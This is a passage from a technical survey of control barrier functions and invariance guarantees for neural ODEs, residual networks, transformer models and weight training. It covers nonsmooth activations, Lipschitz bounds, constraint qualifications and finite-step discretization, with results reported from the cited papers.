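For example, let dx/dt = a·tanh(bx) with a = 2 and b = 0.5, and keep the limit x ≤ 3. At x = 2 with α₁ = α₂ = 2, ψ₁ is 0.48 and the condition on the inner weight b is

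ψ₂ = −2.73 − 1.68u ≥ 0

so b must fall at a rate of at least 1.63. If b were 2.5, the tanh would be almost flat at this point, and u would have about 2,300 times less effect. Xiao and colleagues report a related problem in deeper networks, where the gradient that carries u's influence to the output tends to vanish.

To keep the weights from drifting far, the quadratic program includes a second set of inequalities, which pull each weight back towards its trained value whenever the barrier condition permits. A slack variable for each weight relaxes these inequalities, and the program minimizes ‖u‖² together with a penalty on the slack variables.

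The computation needed to solve the program grows with the cube of its number of variables. The program has one variable per chosen weight for the last layer and two for an inner layer, so an inner layer takes up to eight times as much computation. By the calculation above, the last-layer program could instead use one variable per output component.

### Which set stays invariant

In both versions, the invariant set contains outputs, not weights. The weights change because they act as the control input, and the corrected weights apply only to a single pass through the network, for the input being processed.

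The method can run after training or during it. Training the network and the program together is hard, so Xiao and colleagues alternate between two stages. They first train the weights in the usual way, then hold them fixed and tune the program's constants, such as α₁, to keep the corrected weights as close as possible to the trained ones. The theorems don't limit how the weights change in the first stage, so the specification holds during training only because the program repairs the outputs of each pass.

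### What the experiments found

In the first experiment a neural ODE learned to trace a spiral in the plane while avoiding two discs of radius 0.2. The network f had layers of 2, 50 and 2 neurons. A negative value of h means that the curve entered a disc:

| Weights the program could change | h | Mean squared error | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.031 | 0.510 | 1 |
| 6 in the last layer | 0.0002 | 0.441 | 2.3 |
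| 100 in the last layer | 0.0002 | 0.442 | 8.3 |
| 6 in the hidden layer | 0.003 | 0.393 | 8.3 |
| 100 in the hidden layer | 0.0009 | 0.391 | 19 |

For the last layer, the error is nearly the same with 6 weights as with 100, as expected if the program only corrects the velocity. BarrierNet, which filters the velocity directly, had the same average error over 100 trained models (0.44) when Xiao and colleagues put it inside the trained neural ODE. At this size, the running time relative to the plain neural ODE grew far more slowly than the cubic rate.

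They also predicted the motion of two simulated robots, each with a 17-dimensional state, under 34 limits taken from the range of the data. The plain model broke the limits by up to 1.78, while the corrected one stayed within them with no loss of accuracy. Another model learned the values of a convex function at two points and their midpoint. The correction kept the midpoint value below the average of the other two, even at times beyond the training data, where the plain model failed to do so.

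In the driving experiment, the program changed the network's input, 100 lidar distance readings, instead of its weights. It made the smallest change that kept the resulting steering and acceleration safe. In 100 overtaking tests with noisy lidar, the safety measure, which is negative in a collision, was −17.26 for the plain network and 1.83 for the corrected one. The constraint used the positions of both vehicles, which were assumed to come from other sensors.

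Xiao and colleagues require continuously differentiable activations, which excludes ReLU, and a specification written in advance. Their proof also assumes the weights respond continuously. A solver holds the weights or their rate of change fixed during each step, so a coarse step could still carry the output slightly over the limit.

### Training fixed weights and certifying them

If the trained weights already satisfy the barrier condition, there is no need to solve an optimization program during every pass. In *FI-ODE*, Huang, Jimenez Rodriguez and colleagues (2022) train a neural ODE to satisfy this condition and then try to prove that it does.

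For image classification, the state η is a list of probabilities, one per class, and all of them start equal. The image is a fixed parameter of the velocity, not the starting state. The safe set for an image of class y contains the states in which y has the highest probability. To describe it, Huang and colleagues use the function

V = 1 − (η_y − the largest other probability)

which is at most 1 in the safe set and exactly 1 on its boundary. The starting state lies on the boundary of every class's set, so the velocity has to carry it into the correct one immediately.

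The certificate must also hold if someone alters the image slightly. Let ε be the largest alteration, L_f a Lipschitz constant of the velocity with respect to the image, and L_V one for V. An alteration can change dV/dt by at most εL_V L_f, so it is enough to show that

dV/dt ≤ −εL_V L_f wherever V = 1

Huang and colleagues build the network from orthogonal matrices, which preserve lengths. This makes L_f equal to 1, and L_V is √2. For ε = 0.141, V must therefore fall at a rate of at least 0.2 everywhere on the boundary.

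A small quadratic program inside the network keeps the probabilities valid by finding the closest velocity whose components sum to zero and that never pushes a probability below zero. The solution adds the same number, found by binary search, to every component, then raises any component still below its lower limit to that limit.

The training loss penalizes violations at 512 sampled states per image. At first the samples come from all possible states, and later increasingly from the correct class's set. A loss of zero would still prove nothing about the states in between, so certification uses a grid that covers the whole boundary, together with a bound on how much dV/dt can vary around each grid point. The results on CIFAR-10 depended heavily on the density of the grid and the quality of the bound:

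| Points on the boundary | Bound between points | Images certified |
|---|---|---|
| 367,000 | Lipschitz constant | 0% |
| 5.5 million | Lipschitz constant | 27.4% |
| 41.3 million | Lipschitz constant | 33.5% |
| 41.3 million | CROWN | 42.3% |

Certification took 240 seconds with CROWN, a program that bounds a network's outputs over a range of inputs, and 2.8 seconds without it. The same network correctly classified 78.3 per cent of unaltered images and 67.5 per cent of images altered by an attack program. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, Huang and colleagues certified 95.8 per cent of images for ε = 0.1 and 81.7 per cent for ε = 0.2. The corresponding figures for the best earlier ODE-like model with results on all of MNIST were 83.1 and 50.6 per cent.

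They also trained a controller for a simulated segway, whose state is its tilt, speed and rate of tilting. They certified that the segway stays in a region around the upright position even if each physical constant is off by up to 2 per cent. Harapanahalli and Coogan (2026), in *Certified Robust Invariant Polytope Training in Neural Controlled ODEs*, replace the grid with one bound for each face of a polytope. If the velocity provably points inward on every face, the polytope is invariant. Training and certifying the segway controller took 150 seconds, compared with 2,758 for FI-ODE, but their certified region had about a hundredth of the volume. They also certified a line of 28 vehicles with 56 state variables, which is far too many for a grid.

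Their check takes little enough compute to run after every training step, and their algorithm stops as soon as the check succeeds, which certifies the final weights. Earlier weights in the same run may fail the check, and so may weights produced by further training. FI-ODE likewise certifies one set of weights, so neither method shows that training stays within a safe set.

### What a feedforward network lacks

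The velocity f in the spiral experiment was a feedforward network with layers of 2, 50 and 2 neurons. The barrier condition applies to the output of the differential equation that contains f, and it has no direct counterpart between the layers of f. One reason is that activations in a feedforward network jump from one layer to the next rather than changing continuously in time, so there is no dh/dt to bound.

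The size of the state also changes between layers, so a function h of two outputs can't be evaluated at a layer with 50 neurons. One could choose a separate function for each layer and require each to be non-negative whenever the previous one is. But the specification determines only the last function, and one would have to find the rest.

Most importantly, no output exists until the last layer has finished. Invariance is a statement about a trajectory that starts in a safe set. In the neural ODE above, the input 2 already satisfies x ≤ 3, and every later state is an output that one can check. An image classifier takes in 3,072 numbers for a CIFAR-10 image and produces ten scores. The image isn't a list of scores, so it makes no sense to ask whether it starts in the safe set. (FI-ODE avoids this problem by starting from equal probabilities and letting the image influence only the velocity.)

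The neural ODE above also reuses its weights at every moment, so lowering a weight when the output nears its limit affects the rest of the motion. A typical feedforward network uses each layer once per pass, but one can still correct its final output. For the two-weight network f(x) = abx with input 2, the limit of 3 means ab ≤ 1.5, and a program could lower a to satisfy this. This is a single algebraic constraint and involves no dynamics.

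### When a residual network behaves like an ODE

Residual networks are closer to neural ODEs, because their layers are Euler steps and keep the state's dimension fixed. Zhao and colleagues give the step size as 1, and a step that large can destroy an invariance that holds for the differential equation. For example, the motion dx/dt = −2x never changes the sign of x, so the set x ≥ 0 is invariant. A single residual layer with the same velocity computes x + (−2x) = −x, which moves any positive x out of the set.

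Rotation is another example. According to work on residual networks described by Zhao and colleagues, the weight matrices should have eigenvalues with real parts near zero, so that signals neither explode nor die out. The eigenvalues of an antisymmetric matrix have real parts of exactly zero. In the plane, such a matrix generates a rotation, which keeps every disc around the origin invariant. But an Euler step follows the tangent instead of the circle. At a rotation rate of 1, each layer multiplies the length of the state by √2, so after ten layers the state is 32 times as long.

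The standard error bound for Euler's method shows when the approximation is good. Suppose K layers cover a total time T, and each adds (T/K)F(z). If F has Lipschitz constant L and the exact motion never accelerates by more than M, the network's final state differs from the exact one by at most

(MT/(2LK))(e^(LT) − 1)

The gap shrinks in proportion to 1/K only if the correction that each layer adds also shrinks like 1/K. If the layers have different weights, the weights must also vary smoothly with depth, so that the layers approximate one continuous motion. An ordinary residual network has no factor of 1/K, and nothing in standard training forces neighbouring layers to be similar, so adding layers does not by itself bring the network closer to an ODE. Residual networks for images usually also change width at a few points and have non-residual layers at both ends.

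Where the width is constant, one can drop the ODE and impose a barrier condition on the layers directly:

h(z + f(z)) ≥ (1 − α)h(z), with 0 < α ≤ 1

If every layer meets this condition and h is non-negative before the first layer, h stays non-negative after every layer, however large the steps. For h = x, the layer that turned x into −x fails the condition, while a layer that adds −0.5x meets it with α = 0.5. When h is linear, the condition is also linear in the last weights of each residual block, so a quadratic program could enforce it.

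### Models of transformers without feedforward layers

Transformers, the networks behind most language models, are residual networks of constant width, so researchers have also modelled them as dynamical systems. The state is one vector per token (a word or part of a word). Each layer first uses attention to move information between tokens, then applies the same small two-layer feedforward network to each token separately.

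Silvestre, Rodríguez Abella and Tabuada (2025), in *Stopping LLMs from Going Rogue*, write that papers deriving long-run results from such models typically make simplifying assumptions, such as omitting feedforward layers, that limit the results' direct use. In the standard design, each layer has 4d² attention weights and 8d² feedforward weights for tokens of dimension d, so omitting the feedforward part removes two thirds of the layer's weights.

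The simplified model also loses most of its nonlinearity. If the text has only one token, the token can attend only to itself, and attention reduces to a linear map followed by normalization. The feedforward layer would add the term

W₂σ(W₁y + b₁) + b₂

where y is the token's vector and σ the activation function. An invariance proof for the attention-only model doesn't survive this addition automatically. If attention moves a token inward at speed 0.1 at some boundary point, and the feedforward term moves it outward at 0.2, the token leaves the set.

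Silvestre and colleagues put the feedforward term back into the continuous model and use a second-order barrier condition to constrain the last token by steering the first. The feedforward layer acts on each token separately, so the first token can influence the last only through attention. The added term therefore changes how large a correction the last token needs, but not whether steering the first token can provide it. Their model approximates a transformer to first order when steps are small, but a real transformer takes a limited number of large steps. They prove their results for the continuous model and report no experiments on a trained transformer.

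## Smoothness and regularity assumptions that feedforward networks break

The invariance theorem for safe gradient flow assumes that the gradients of the loss and the constraints are locally Lipschitz, and that a constraint qualification holds. Related convergence and certification results often also assume a global Lipschitz constant or a bounded safe set. A feedforward network can violate all of these assumptions. Under some violations the invariance theorem no longer applies, so the weights can leave a set that passed the test. In other cases the theorem still applies, but its constants become so large that it guarantees very little.

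### Kinks in the loss

ReLU has slope 0 for negative inputs and slope 1 for positive ones, so the loss gradient can jump when a neuron's input changes sign on a training example. With a ReLU, the two-weight network becomes f(x) = a·max(bx, 0). Training it on the single input x = 1 with target 2 gives b, at a = 1, a velocity of 0 if b is slightly negative and about 2 if b is slightly positive. *Why Smooth Stability Assumptions Fail for ReLU Learning* (2025) uses such a jump to prove that the loss gradient of a single ReLU neuron has no finite Lipschitz constant.

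A run that starts exactly at a = 1, b = 0 can stay there forever, or b can grow until the network fits the target, so the set b ≤ 0 is not invariant. But if we follow a common convention and set ReLU's slope at zero to 0, the velocity at that point is zero and the set passes Nagumo's test. The theorem's guarantee therefore fails here, as it did for the motion dx/dt = √|x|.

E and Wojtowytsch (2020), in *On the Banach spaces associated with multi-layer ReLU networks*, give a similar example with one neuron and one data point. When smooth functions approximate the ReLU, the neuron stays still in the limit if their slope at zero is 0 and learns if it is 1. *Early Neuron Alignment in Two-layer ReLU Networks with Small Initialization* (2023) adds that the neuron can also stay still for any length of time and then start moving. A positive slope at zero does not fix the problem, because with a target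 of −1 there is then no ordinary solution. The neuron can't stay at the kink, where its velocity isn't zero, and can't move into the inactive region, where its velocity is zero.

The usual remedy is the Clarke subdifferential. At a point θ, take the limits of the loss gradient along all sequences of differentiable points that approach θ, and then add all weighted averages of these limits. For ReLU at zero, this gives every slope from 0 to 1. Training then follows a differential inclusion,

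dθ/dt ∈ −∂L(θ)

where ∂L(θ) is the Clarke subdifferential and any velocity in the set is allowed. *Mildly Overparameterized ReLU Networks on Orthogonal Data* (2026) cites a classical theorem that such inclusions have at least one solution for some time. The theorem doesn't say that there is only one. *Early Directional Convergence in Deep Homogeneous Neural Networks for Small Initializations* (2024) excludes ReLU from its main theorem for a related reason: without a locally Lipschitz gradient, its proof can't show that two solutions which start close together stay close for long enough.

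*Early Neuron Alignment* describes its examples with non-unique solutions as rare cases that random initialization avoids, but runs that reach a kink are not as rare. Memana (2026), in *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition*, studies one ReLU neuron that learns to add two numbers modulo a prime p ≥ 5. An appendix developed with the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol proves that, from an open set of starting weights, the run reaches several kinks and stays on them forever. One training example keeps pushing the neuron's input weights up. As soon as this makes the neuron active on certain other examples, they push the weights back down, so the neuron's input on those examples stays at exactly zero. For p = 5, this happens on 8 of the 25 examples. A Gaussian initialization lands in this open set with positive probability, so a proof can't ignore kinks just because they have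 zero volume. The solution is still unique in this case.

Invariance can hold even when solutions are not unique. *Safety-Critical Control of Discontinuous Systems with Nonsmooth Safe Sets* (Alyaseen, Atanasov and Cortés, 2024) considers systems whose velocity jumps. It uses Filippov solutions, which at a jump may follow any weighted average of the nearby velocities. If h is smooth and the controller enforces the barrier inequality near the boundary wherever the velocity is continuous, no Filippov solution can leave the set, because the inequality is linear in the velocity and so holds for any weighted average of velocities that satisfy it. The paper also requires that at each boundary point a single input can push the state inward under all the velocities that meet there. An additive correction to the weights can do this whenever ∇h is nonzero.

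The disc a² + b² ≤ 3 therefore stays invariant under safe gradient flow when the two-weight network has a ReLU. More than one solution starts at the boundary point (√3, 0), but all of them remain in the disc. For a smooth constraint on the weights themselves, kinks in the loss can make solutions non-unique, but solutions that start in the safe set still stay there.

There are two known ways to restore uniqueness as well. In *Existence, uniqueness, and convergence rates for gradient flows*, Eberle, Jentzen and colleagues (2021) average the loss over a continuous distribution of inputs with a bounded density. Each neuron's kink then affects a set of inputs with probability zero, unless the neuron's incoming weights and bias are all zero. For networks with one hidden layer, they prove that exactly one solution exists in which a neuron that reaches this all-zero state stays in it. The argument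 doesn't apply to a finite training set, which has no density. E and Wojtowytsch explain that it also doesn't extend to several hidden layers, because the input to a deeper neuron can be zero on a set of positive probability.

The other way is to use a smooth activation such as softplus, (1/β)log(1 + e^(βz)). It differs from ReLU by at most (ln 2)/β, but its slope can change at a rate of up to β/4. With β = 100, the difference is at most 0.007 and the rate is up to 25. Smoothing thus removes the failure that voids the theorem, but introduces a large constant.

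### Safe sets with corners

The constraint function has kinks of its own if it depends on the outputs of a ReLU network, or if it is the smallest of several functions. Zhang, Vorobeychik and colleagues (2023), in *Exact Verification of ReLU Neural Control Barrier Functions*, show that testing the gradient wherever it exists is then not enough. The state in their example is a point in the plane, with

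dx₁/dt = x₁ + u
dx₂/dt = −x₁ + 5x₂

and a small ReLU network computes the barrier h = 1 − |x₁| − |x₂|. The set h ≥ 0 is a diamond. On each of its four edges, some input u satisfies the barrier inequality. Near the top corner (0, 1), the right-hand edge requires u to be at most −5 and the left-hand edge requires it to be at least 5. At the corner itself x₂ rises at speed 5 whatever u is, so the point leaves the diamond.

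The nonsmooth form of Nagumo's theorem replaces the gradient with the tangent cone, which contains the directions that do not leave the set to first order. At a smooth boundary point the cone is a half-space, and at the top of the diamond it is a downward-pointing wedge. The velocity must lie in the cone at every boundary point. For a ReLU barrier, Zhang and colleagues turn this into a finite check. The boundary consists of flat pieces, one for each pattern of active neurons. At every boundary point, the velocity must keep the state within at least one adjoining activation region and not decrease h in that region.

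The number of pieces limits this method. In *SEEV*, Zhang, Qin and colleagues (2024) report that the exact check remains intractable for high-dimensional systems, and they train the barrier network to have fewer pieces near the boundary. In both papers, the state belongs to a physical system and the barrier network's weights are fixed during the check. If the state is instead the weights of a network being trained, the pieces are usually curved as well, because the outputs contain products of weights such as ab.

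Correcting only for the currently tightest constraint is also dangerous at corners. Alyaseen and colleagues illustrate this with a wedge-shaped safe set whose tip is at (1, 0). Near the tip, their controller produces a velocity of (1/3, −1/3) above the horizontal axis, parallel to the upper edge, and (1/3, 1/3) below it, parallel to the lower edge. Each velocity satisfies the tightest constraint on its side, but a Filippov solution on the axis can follow their average, (1/3, 0), and leave the set through the tip.

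The remedy is to enforce all constraints everywhere, as safe gradient flow does. For sets that are unions of simpler sets, Alyaseen and colleagues add transition functions, which relax inactive constraints so that the state can pass from one part to another. They prove that their program has a solution if the boundary is closed and bounded. *Deterministic Non-Smooth Safety via Dual-Algebraic Control Barrier Functions* (2026) also treats the minimum of several smooth constraints with Clarke gradients and Filippov solutions.

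Nonsmooth activations cause more trouble for high-order barriers because these barriers need second derivatives. Suppose h = 1 − a·max(b, 0), with a = 3, and momentum carries b upward through zero at speed 2. Just before b reaches zero, h = 1 and dh/dt = 0, so with α₁ = 4 the first link of the chain is ψ₁ = 4, and no correction is active. Just after, dh/dt = −6 and ψ₁ = −2. The run has instantly left the certified set, and once b had reached the kink, no finite force could have prevented the jump. The theorem for high-order barriers therefore no longer applies. A smooth activation restores it but has very large second derivatives near the former kink. Correcting the weights directly avoids the need for second derivatives.

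### Gradient bounds that grow with the weights

With smooth activations and a smooth loss, a feedforward network's loss gradient is locally Lipschitz, which is enough for Nagumo's theorem. But generally no single Lipschitz constant holds for all weights. On the disc a² + b² ≤ R², the smallest Lipschitz constant for the gradient of the original two-weight loss is 1.5R² + 2, which is 6.5 for R² = 3 and 152 for R² = 100.

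Depth makes the growth much faster. Take K layers with one weight each, all equal to s, and the loss ½(product of the weights − 2)². The largest curvature is then

(2K − 1)s^(2K−2) − 2(K − 1)s^(K−2)

| Layers | s = 1 | s = 2 | s = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 10 | 298 |
| 5 | 1 | 2,240 | 900 million |
| 10 | 1 | 5 million | 1.9 × 10¹⁹ |

The last column corresponds to the largest spectral norm per layer that Muon permits with λ = 0.1.

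Two recent papers prove polynomial bounds for realistic networks. *Convergence Guarantees of Gradient Descent for Neural Networks via Generalized Lipschitz Smoothness* (2026) covers feedforward networks of any width and depth if the activation function grows at most linearly and both the function and its derivative are Lipschitz. *Convergence of Gradient Descent for General Neural Network Architectures* (2026) covers a wider class of architectures and bounds the change in the gradient by the distance moved times a polynomial in the norms of the weight blocks.

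Some optimization theorems use a weaker assumption that lets the curvature grow with the size of the gradient. *Recent Advances in Non-convex Smoothness Conditions* (2024) proves that even deep linear networks violate conditions of this type. In the two-weight network, for example, the gradient is zero everywhere on the curve ab = 2, but the largest curvature at each point is a² + b². This is about a million at (1000, 0.002) and has no upper limit along the curve, so no function of the gradient's size can bound the curvature.

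The invariance theorem still holds without a global constant, but one standard proof that solutions exist for all time no longer applies, because it requires the speed to grow at most linearly with the size of the weights. *Early Neuron Alignment* recovers this condition for its two-layer networks by using the fact that the loss does not increase. In the two-weight network, the speed is |ab − 2|·‖θ‖, which is at most √(2L(0))·‖θ‖ for the same reason. For deeper networks, the earlier bound on the distance travelled shows that solutions exist for all time.

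Limiting the norms of the weights makes the constant finite, but it can still be enormous, as the table shows. Changing the architecture can remove the dependence on depth. *On the Depth Transfer of Neural Optimizers via L-Smoothness* (2026) proves that, under certain assumptions, scaling by a factor proportional to 1/K gives the loss gradient a Lipschitz constant that does not depend on the number of layers K. This guarantee does not cover networks without the scaling. As a simple illustration of its effect, ten layers that each multiply their input by 2 multiply it by 1,024 in total, but if each multiplies it by 1 + 2/10 instead, the total is about 6.2.

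A local certificate uses the Lipschitz constant only near the current weights. *Why Smooth Stability Assumptions Fail for ReLU Learning* points out that this can work even for ReLU, as long as the weights do not cross a kink. But the region without kinks may be tiny. A layer with 1,000 neurons and 10,000 training examples has ten million neuron inputs. If they follow a standard normal distribution, the smallest in magnitude is typically about 10⁻⁷, so a very small change in the weights can cross a kink.

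### Constraint gradients that vanish

Suppose two weights a and b must have a non-negative product, so the safe set is where h = ab ≥ 0. The gradient of h is (b, a), which is zero at the origin. The origin is on the boundary of the safe set, so the Mangasarian–Fromovitz condition (MFCQ) fails there. If momentum moves the weights away from the origin with constant velocity (1, −1), the barrier inequality at the origin is 0 ≥ 0, which holds, but after time t the product is −t² and the weights are outside the safe set. The invariance theorem therefore does not apply to runs that start at the origin.

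Runs that start strictly inside are still safe and never reach the origin, because the barrier inequality guarantees ab ≥ a(0)b(0)e^(−αt). But close to the origin, the correction becomes sensitive to small errors in ∇h. At (0.001, 0) with the same uncorrected velocity, the correction is only (0, 1), but the multiplier λ that produces it is 1,000, so an error of 0.001 in ∇h would change the correction by about 1.

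Requiring ab ≥ 0.01 instead removes the problem, since the gradient then has length at least 0.14 everywhere on the boundary. More generally, if h is infinitely differentiable, Sard's theorem implies that ∇h is non-zero on the whole boundary h = c for almost every margin c. The theorem gives no positive lower bound on the gradient's length, so the correction may still be very sensitive to errors. For this constraint, one could also require a ≥ 0 and b ≥ 0 separately. The gradients of these two constraints never vanish, but they exclude the safe weights where a and b are both negative.

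Inactive ReLU neurons cause a version of the problem that is harder to fix. Suppose f(x) = a·max(bx, 0) must be at least 1 at x = 1. If b is negative, the output is 0 and small weight changes don't affect it. Then h = −1 and ∇h = 0, so the barrier inequality requires 0 ≥ α, which is impossible. The quadratic program has no solution, so a run that starts there can't be steered back to the safe set.

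Training can itself produce such neurons. Memana constructs starting weights from which the neuron is active on one example, but the output weight for the correct answer is lower than the others. Increasing the neuron's activation favours the wrong answers, so gradient flow reduces the activation until it reaches zero in finite time. After that, every gradient is zero and the weights stop changing. This happens for an open set of starting weights and for every solution of the differential inclusion. With gradient descent at a fixed step size, the neuron can die in a single update.

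Smoothness alone does not solve the problem, because Memana's results also cover smooth activations that are exactly zero for negative inputs. Softplus always has a positive slope, so in theory a correction exists. However, with β = 1 and a neuron input of −20, the slope is only 2 × 10⁻⁹. If a = 1, raising the output at rate 1 through the incoming weight then requires a velocity of about 500 million, which is too large to use.

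An output bias (a constant added to the output) is a better repair. The derivative of the output with respect to the bias is always 1, so a constraint on a single output always has a correcting direction, even if every neuron is inactive. But the bias shifts the outputs for all inputs equally, so it can't help if the output has to rise for one input and fall for another.

### Unbounded safe sets

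Rescaling a to ca and b to b/c leaves the function unchanged, so a safe set defined by the outputs alone is unbounded, as are the sublevel sets of the loss. For example, the set |ab| ≤ 1, which keeps the output no larger in magnitude than the input, contains both (1, 1) and (1000, 0.001). E and Wojtowytsch note that in ReLU networks this symmetry can lead to weights of very different magnitude in different layers.

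An unbounded set mostly weakens the guarantees. A trajectory that satisfies the barrier inequality still stays in the set, but there may be no constant α that works everywhere, as in the earlier example with the constraint ab ≤ 2. The uncorrected velocity has length 1,000 at (1000, 0.001) and 1.4 at (1, 1), although the two networks compute the same function. Theorems that require a bounded set, including the result that safe gradient flow always converges to a KKT point, do not apply.

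Adding a norm limit makes the set bounded. For two weights, this need not exclude any function, because every product with |ab| ≤ 1 has a balanced representation with a² + b² = 2|ab| ≤ 2, which lies inside the disc with R² = 3. In larger networks, it is harder to know how small the norm limit can be before it excludes functions needed for the task.

Alternatively, we can use the conservation of a² − b², which follows from the same symmetry. A correction for a constraint on ab preserves a² − b², because the constraint's gradient has the same symmetry as the loss gradient. Each trajectory is therefore bounded, but the bound depends on where the trajectory starts, so no single bound holds for the whole safe set.

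### Constraints on many inputs

A limit on a network's behaviour usually applies to many inputs, and each input adds a constraint on the weights. These constraints can be redundant. If the two-weight network's output must not exceed 1.5x at x = 1 and x = 2, the constraint functions are 1.5 − ab and 3 − 2ab. Their gradients are parallel, so the linear independence condition (LICQ) fails. MFCQ still holds, because reducing ab increases both functions, and the set is still invariant. Only the theorems that require LICQ, such as the one on convergence, no longer apply. LICQ always fails when there are more active constraints than weights.

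Conflicting constraints are more serious because they can violate MFCQ, as the disc and the constraint ab ≥ 1.5 did earlier. In a larger network, two nearly identical images with different labels can come close to violating it. If the two constraint gradients have length 1 and are 0.01 radians away from pointing in opposite directions, MFCQ holds, but the weights must move at a speed of about 200 to increase both constraint functions at rate 1.

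Inside the safe set, a conflict between constraints can make the corrected velocity jump, which breaks the proof of invariance. Outside the set, the quadratic program may have no solution. Allibhoy and Cortés therefore define an extended version of MFCQ, which requires a single direction that improves all active and violated constraints. This condition can easily fail when neurons are inactive, since the output bias moves all the outputs together.

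A common way to keep the program solvable is to add a slack variable s ≥ 0 to the inequality,

∇h·v ≥ −αh − s

and penalize large values of s. The program then has a solution even if the constraints conflict, but the original guarantee no longer holds when s is positive. What remains is a weaker bound. If s never exceeds s_max, a run that starts in the safe set satisfies h ≥ −s_max/α at all later times. With α = 1 and s_max = 0.1, the violation is at most 0.1. To use this as a guarantee one has to know s_max before training, and the program reveals s only as training proceeds.

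Another slack-variable method replaces each inequality with an equation, h = y², and trains y along with the weights. Allibhoy and Cortés decided against it because it adds a variable for every constraint and creates false resting points. In the disc with R² = 9, for example, the flow would have a resting point on the boundary at a = b = √4.5, where y = 0. The loss there is 3.1, even though the disc contains perfect solutions and moving inward would reduce the loss.

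## Finite step sizes

With α = 4, safe gradient flow keeps the two-weight network in the disc a² + b² ≤ 3. At a = b = 1, h = 1 and dh/dt = −4, which satisfies the barrier inequality with equality, so the flow makes no correction and both weights increase at rate 1. A single optimizer step of size η = 0.25 with this velocity moves the weights to (1.25, 1.25), where h = −0.125, outside the safe set.

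The invariance proof assumes that the velocity adjusts continuously as the weights move, so that correction begins immediately. An optimizer computes the velocity once per step and then moves the weights in a straight line, which makes the correction come too late. *ASAP* (2026) raises the same problem for planners that generate a robot's path in a few large steps.

### The missing curvature term

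A Taylor expansion shows where the error comes from. After a step ηv,

h(θ + ηv) = h + η∇h·v + (η²/2) v·(∇²h)v + higher-order terms

The barrier inequality ensures that the first two terms add up to at least (1 − αη)h, but it does not bound the third, which depends on the curvature of h. For the disc, the third term is −η²‖v‖² and there are no higher-order terms. In the example, the three terms are 1, −1 and −0.125.

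A smaller α slows the weights and so reduces the curvature term. With α = 1, the same step from (1, 1) ends at h = 0.742, slightly below the 0.75 that the first two terms predict. But no choice of α or η keeps the step inside the disc from every starting point. At the boundary point (1.618, 0.618), safe gradient flow removes the outward part of the velocity, leaving only the part tangent to the circle. Any straight step along this tangent leaves the disc, ending at h = −1.67η². *Anytime-Feasible First-Order Optimization via Safe Sequential QCQP* (Wang and Fazlyab, 2025) describes this failure for curved constraints in general and compares it to the Maratos effect, a known difficulty of optimizers that treat curved constraints as if they were flat.

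The violations do stay small if the steps are small. Let K be a Lipschitz constant for ∇h and V an upper bound on the speed of the weights. If αη ≤ 1 and the program for the correction still has a solution just outside the set, a run that starts in the set satisfies

h ≥ −KηV²/(2α)

at every later step. With K = 2, V = 2, α = 1 and η = 0.01, the violation is at most 0.04. One can therefore keep the weights in the original set by enforcing h ≥ 0.04 instead of h ≥ 0, provided that V is known in advance.

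### A barrier condition for steps

It is also possible to drop the continuous condition and compare the values of h before and after the step:

h(next) ≥ (1 − γ)h(now), with 0 < γ ≤ 1

*Safe Non-Stochastic Control of Control-Affine Systems* (2023) defines discrete-time control barrier functions by this inequality, with a constant γ in place of αη. The bound for Lion had exactly this form. Applying the inequality k times shows that h is at least (1 − γ)ᵏh(0) after k steps, so a run that starts in the safe set stays in it. At γ = 1 the condition only requires the next weights to be safe, and a larger γ would let h change sign. The proof needs no derivatives, so it also covers networks that are not differentiable everywhere.

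A machine could satisfy the condition and still become unsafe between two control updates, because it passes through every state in between. *Control Barrier Functions for Cyber-Physical Systems and Applications to NMPC* (2021) prevents this by adding a margin for the largest change that can occur between updates. Training doesn't need that margin, because the network never runs with the weights that lie between one step and the next. A training run can therefore also jump across an unsafe region from one part of a safe set to another, which a continuous trajectory can't do.

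The discrete condition is harder to enforce than the continuous one. The continuous condition is linear in the velocity, but h(θ + s) can depend on the step s in a complicated way, so a quadratic program can't find the smallest correction in general. A simpler condition is sufficient:

∇h·s − (K/2)‖s‖² ≥ −γh

The second term subtracts the most that curvature can cost. Completing the square turns this into

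‖s − ∇h/K‖² ≤ ‖∇h‖²/K² + 2γh/K

so the permitted steps form a ball. For the disc, K = 2 and the condition is exact. With γ = 1 it shortens the step from (1, 1) to about (0.225, 0.225), which ends at the best point in the disc. For a deep network K can be enormous. On the boundary, where h = 0, the ball has radius ‖∇h‖/K, so if ∇h has length 1 and K is a million, no permitted step is longer than two millionths.

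Ravula and Ramesh (2026), in *Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Aware Latent-Space Motion Planning*, apply the discrete condition to Adam without using K. They use Adam to move a point in a seven-dimensional space that encodes the positions of a robot arm, not to train a network. The program takes an ordinary Adam step and evaluates a learned barrier at the new point. If the value is too low, the program moves the point along the barrier's gradient by the amount that would be enough if the barrier were linear. It then resets Adam's running averages, which would otherwise keep pushing against the correction. With one fixed obstacle, 75.6 per cent of plans reached the target without a collision, 12 percentage points more than with the best of 35 settings of a collision classifier. With random obstacles, 33 per cent of plans reached the target without a collision.

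A linear correction like this one is only approximate. It moves the weights from (1.25, 1.25), where the step landed, to (1.225, 1.225), where h = −0.00125. This makes the violation a hundred times smaller, but the weights are still outside the safe set.

### Step sizes for safe gradient flow

Robust safe gradient flow, introduced earlier, keeps the weights in the safe set when discretized, provided the steps are small enough. Mestres and colleagues point out that this discretization is a special case of the moving balls method from optimization, in which the permitted steps form a ball. Its weakness is that choosing the step size requires knowing K before training.

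Wang and Fazlyab remove this requirement. They use almost the same condition on the velocity,

∇h·v ≥ −αh + w‖v‖²

but choose the step size by trial. The program starts with a step size of 1 and shrinks it by a fixed factor until every constraint holds at the new point and the loss has fallen by a sufficient amount. The search always ends, because any step size below 1/α, 2w/K and a similar limit for the loss passes both tests. Without the term w‖v‖² it might never end, since at a boundary point with a tangent velocity no positive step size passes.

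The program estimates w during the run from how much ∇h changes between steps. An estimate that is too low leads to extra attempts but can't make the result unsafe, because the program checks each constraint at the new point before accepting the point. This check only works for constraints that the program can evaluate exactly, such as a norm limit on the weights.

In a simulation, the method planned the movements of four cars around one another and three obstacles, a problem with 320 variables and 2,320 constraints. It satisfied every constraint at every iteration. A standard method, sequential quadratic programming, lowered the objective faster but slightly violated constraints before it converged. Fewer than 10 per cent of the constraints were close to their limits at any time, and a version of the method that considered only those, plus a few others for stability, took 49 seconds instead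 of 187. Requiring the loss to fall at every step did no harm here, but it would considerably slow the training of a typical neural network.

### Drift of conserved quantities

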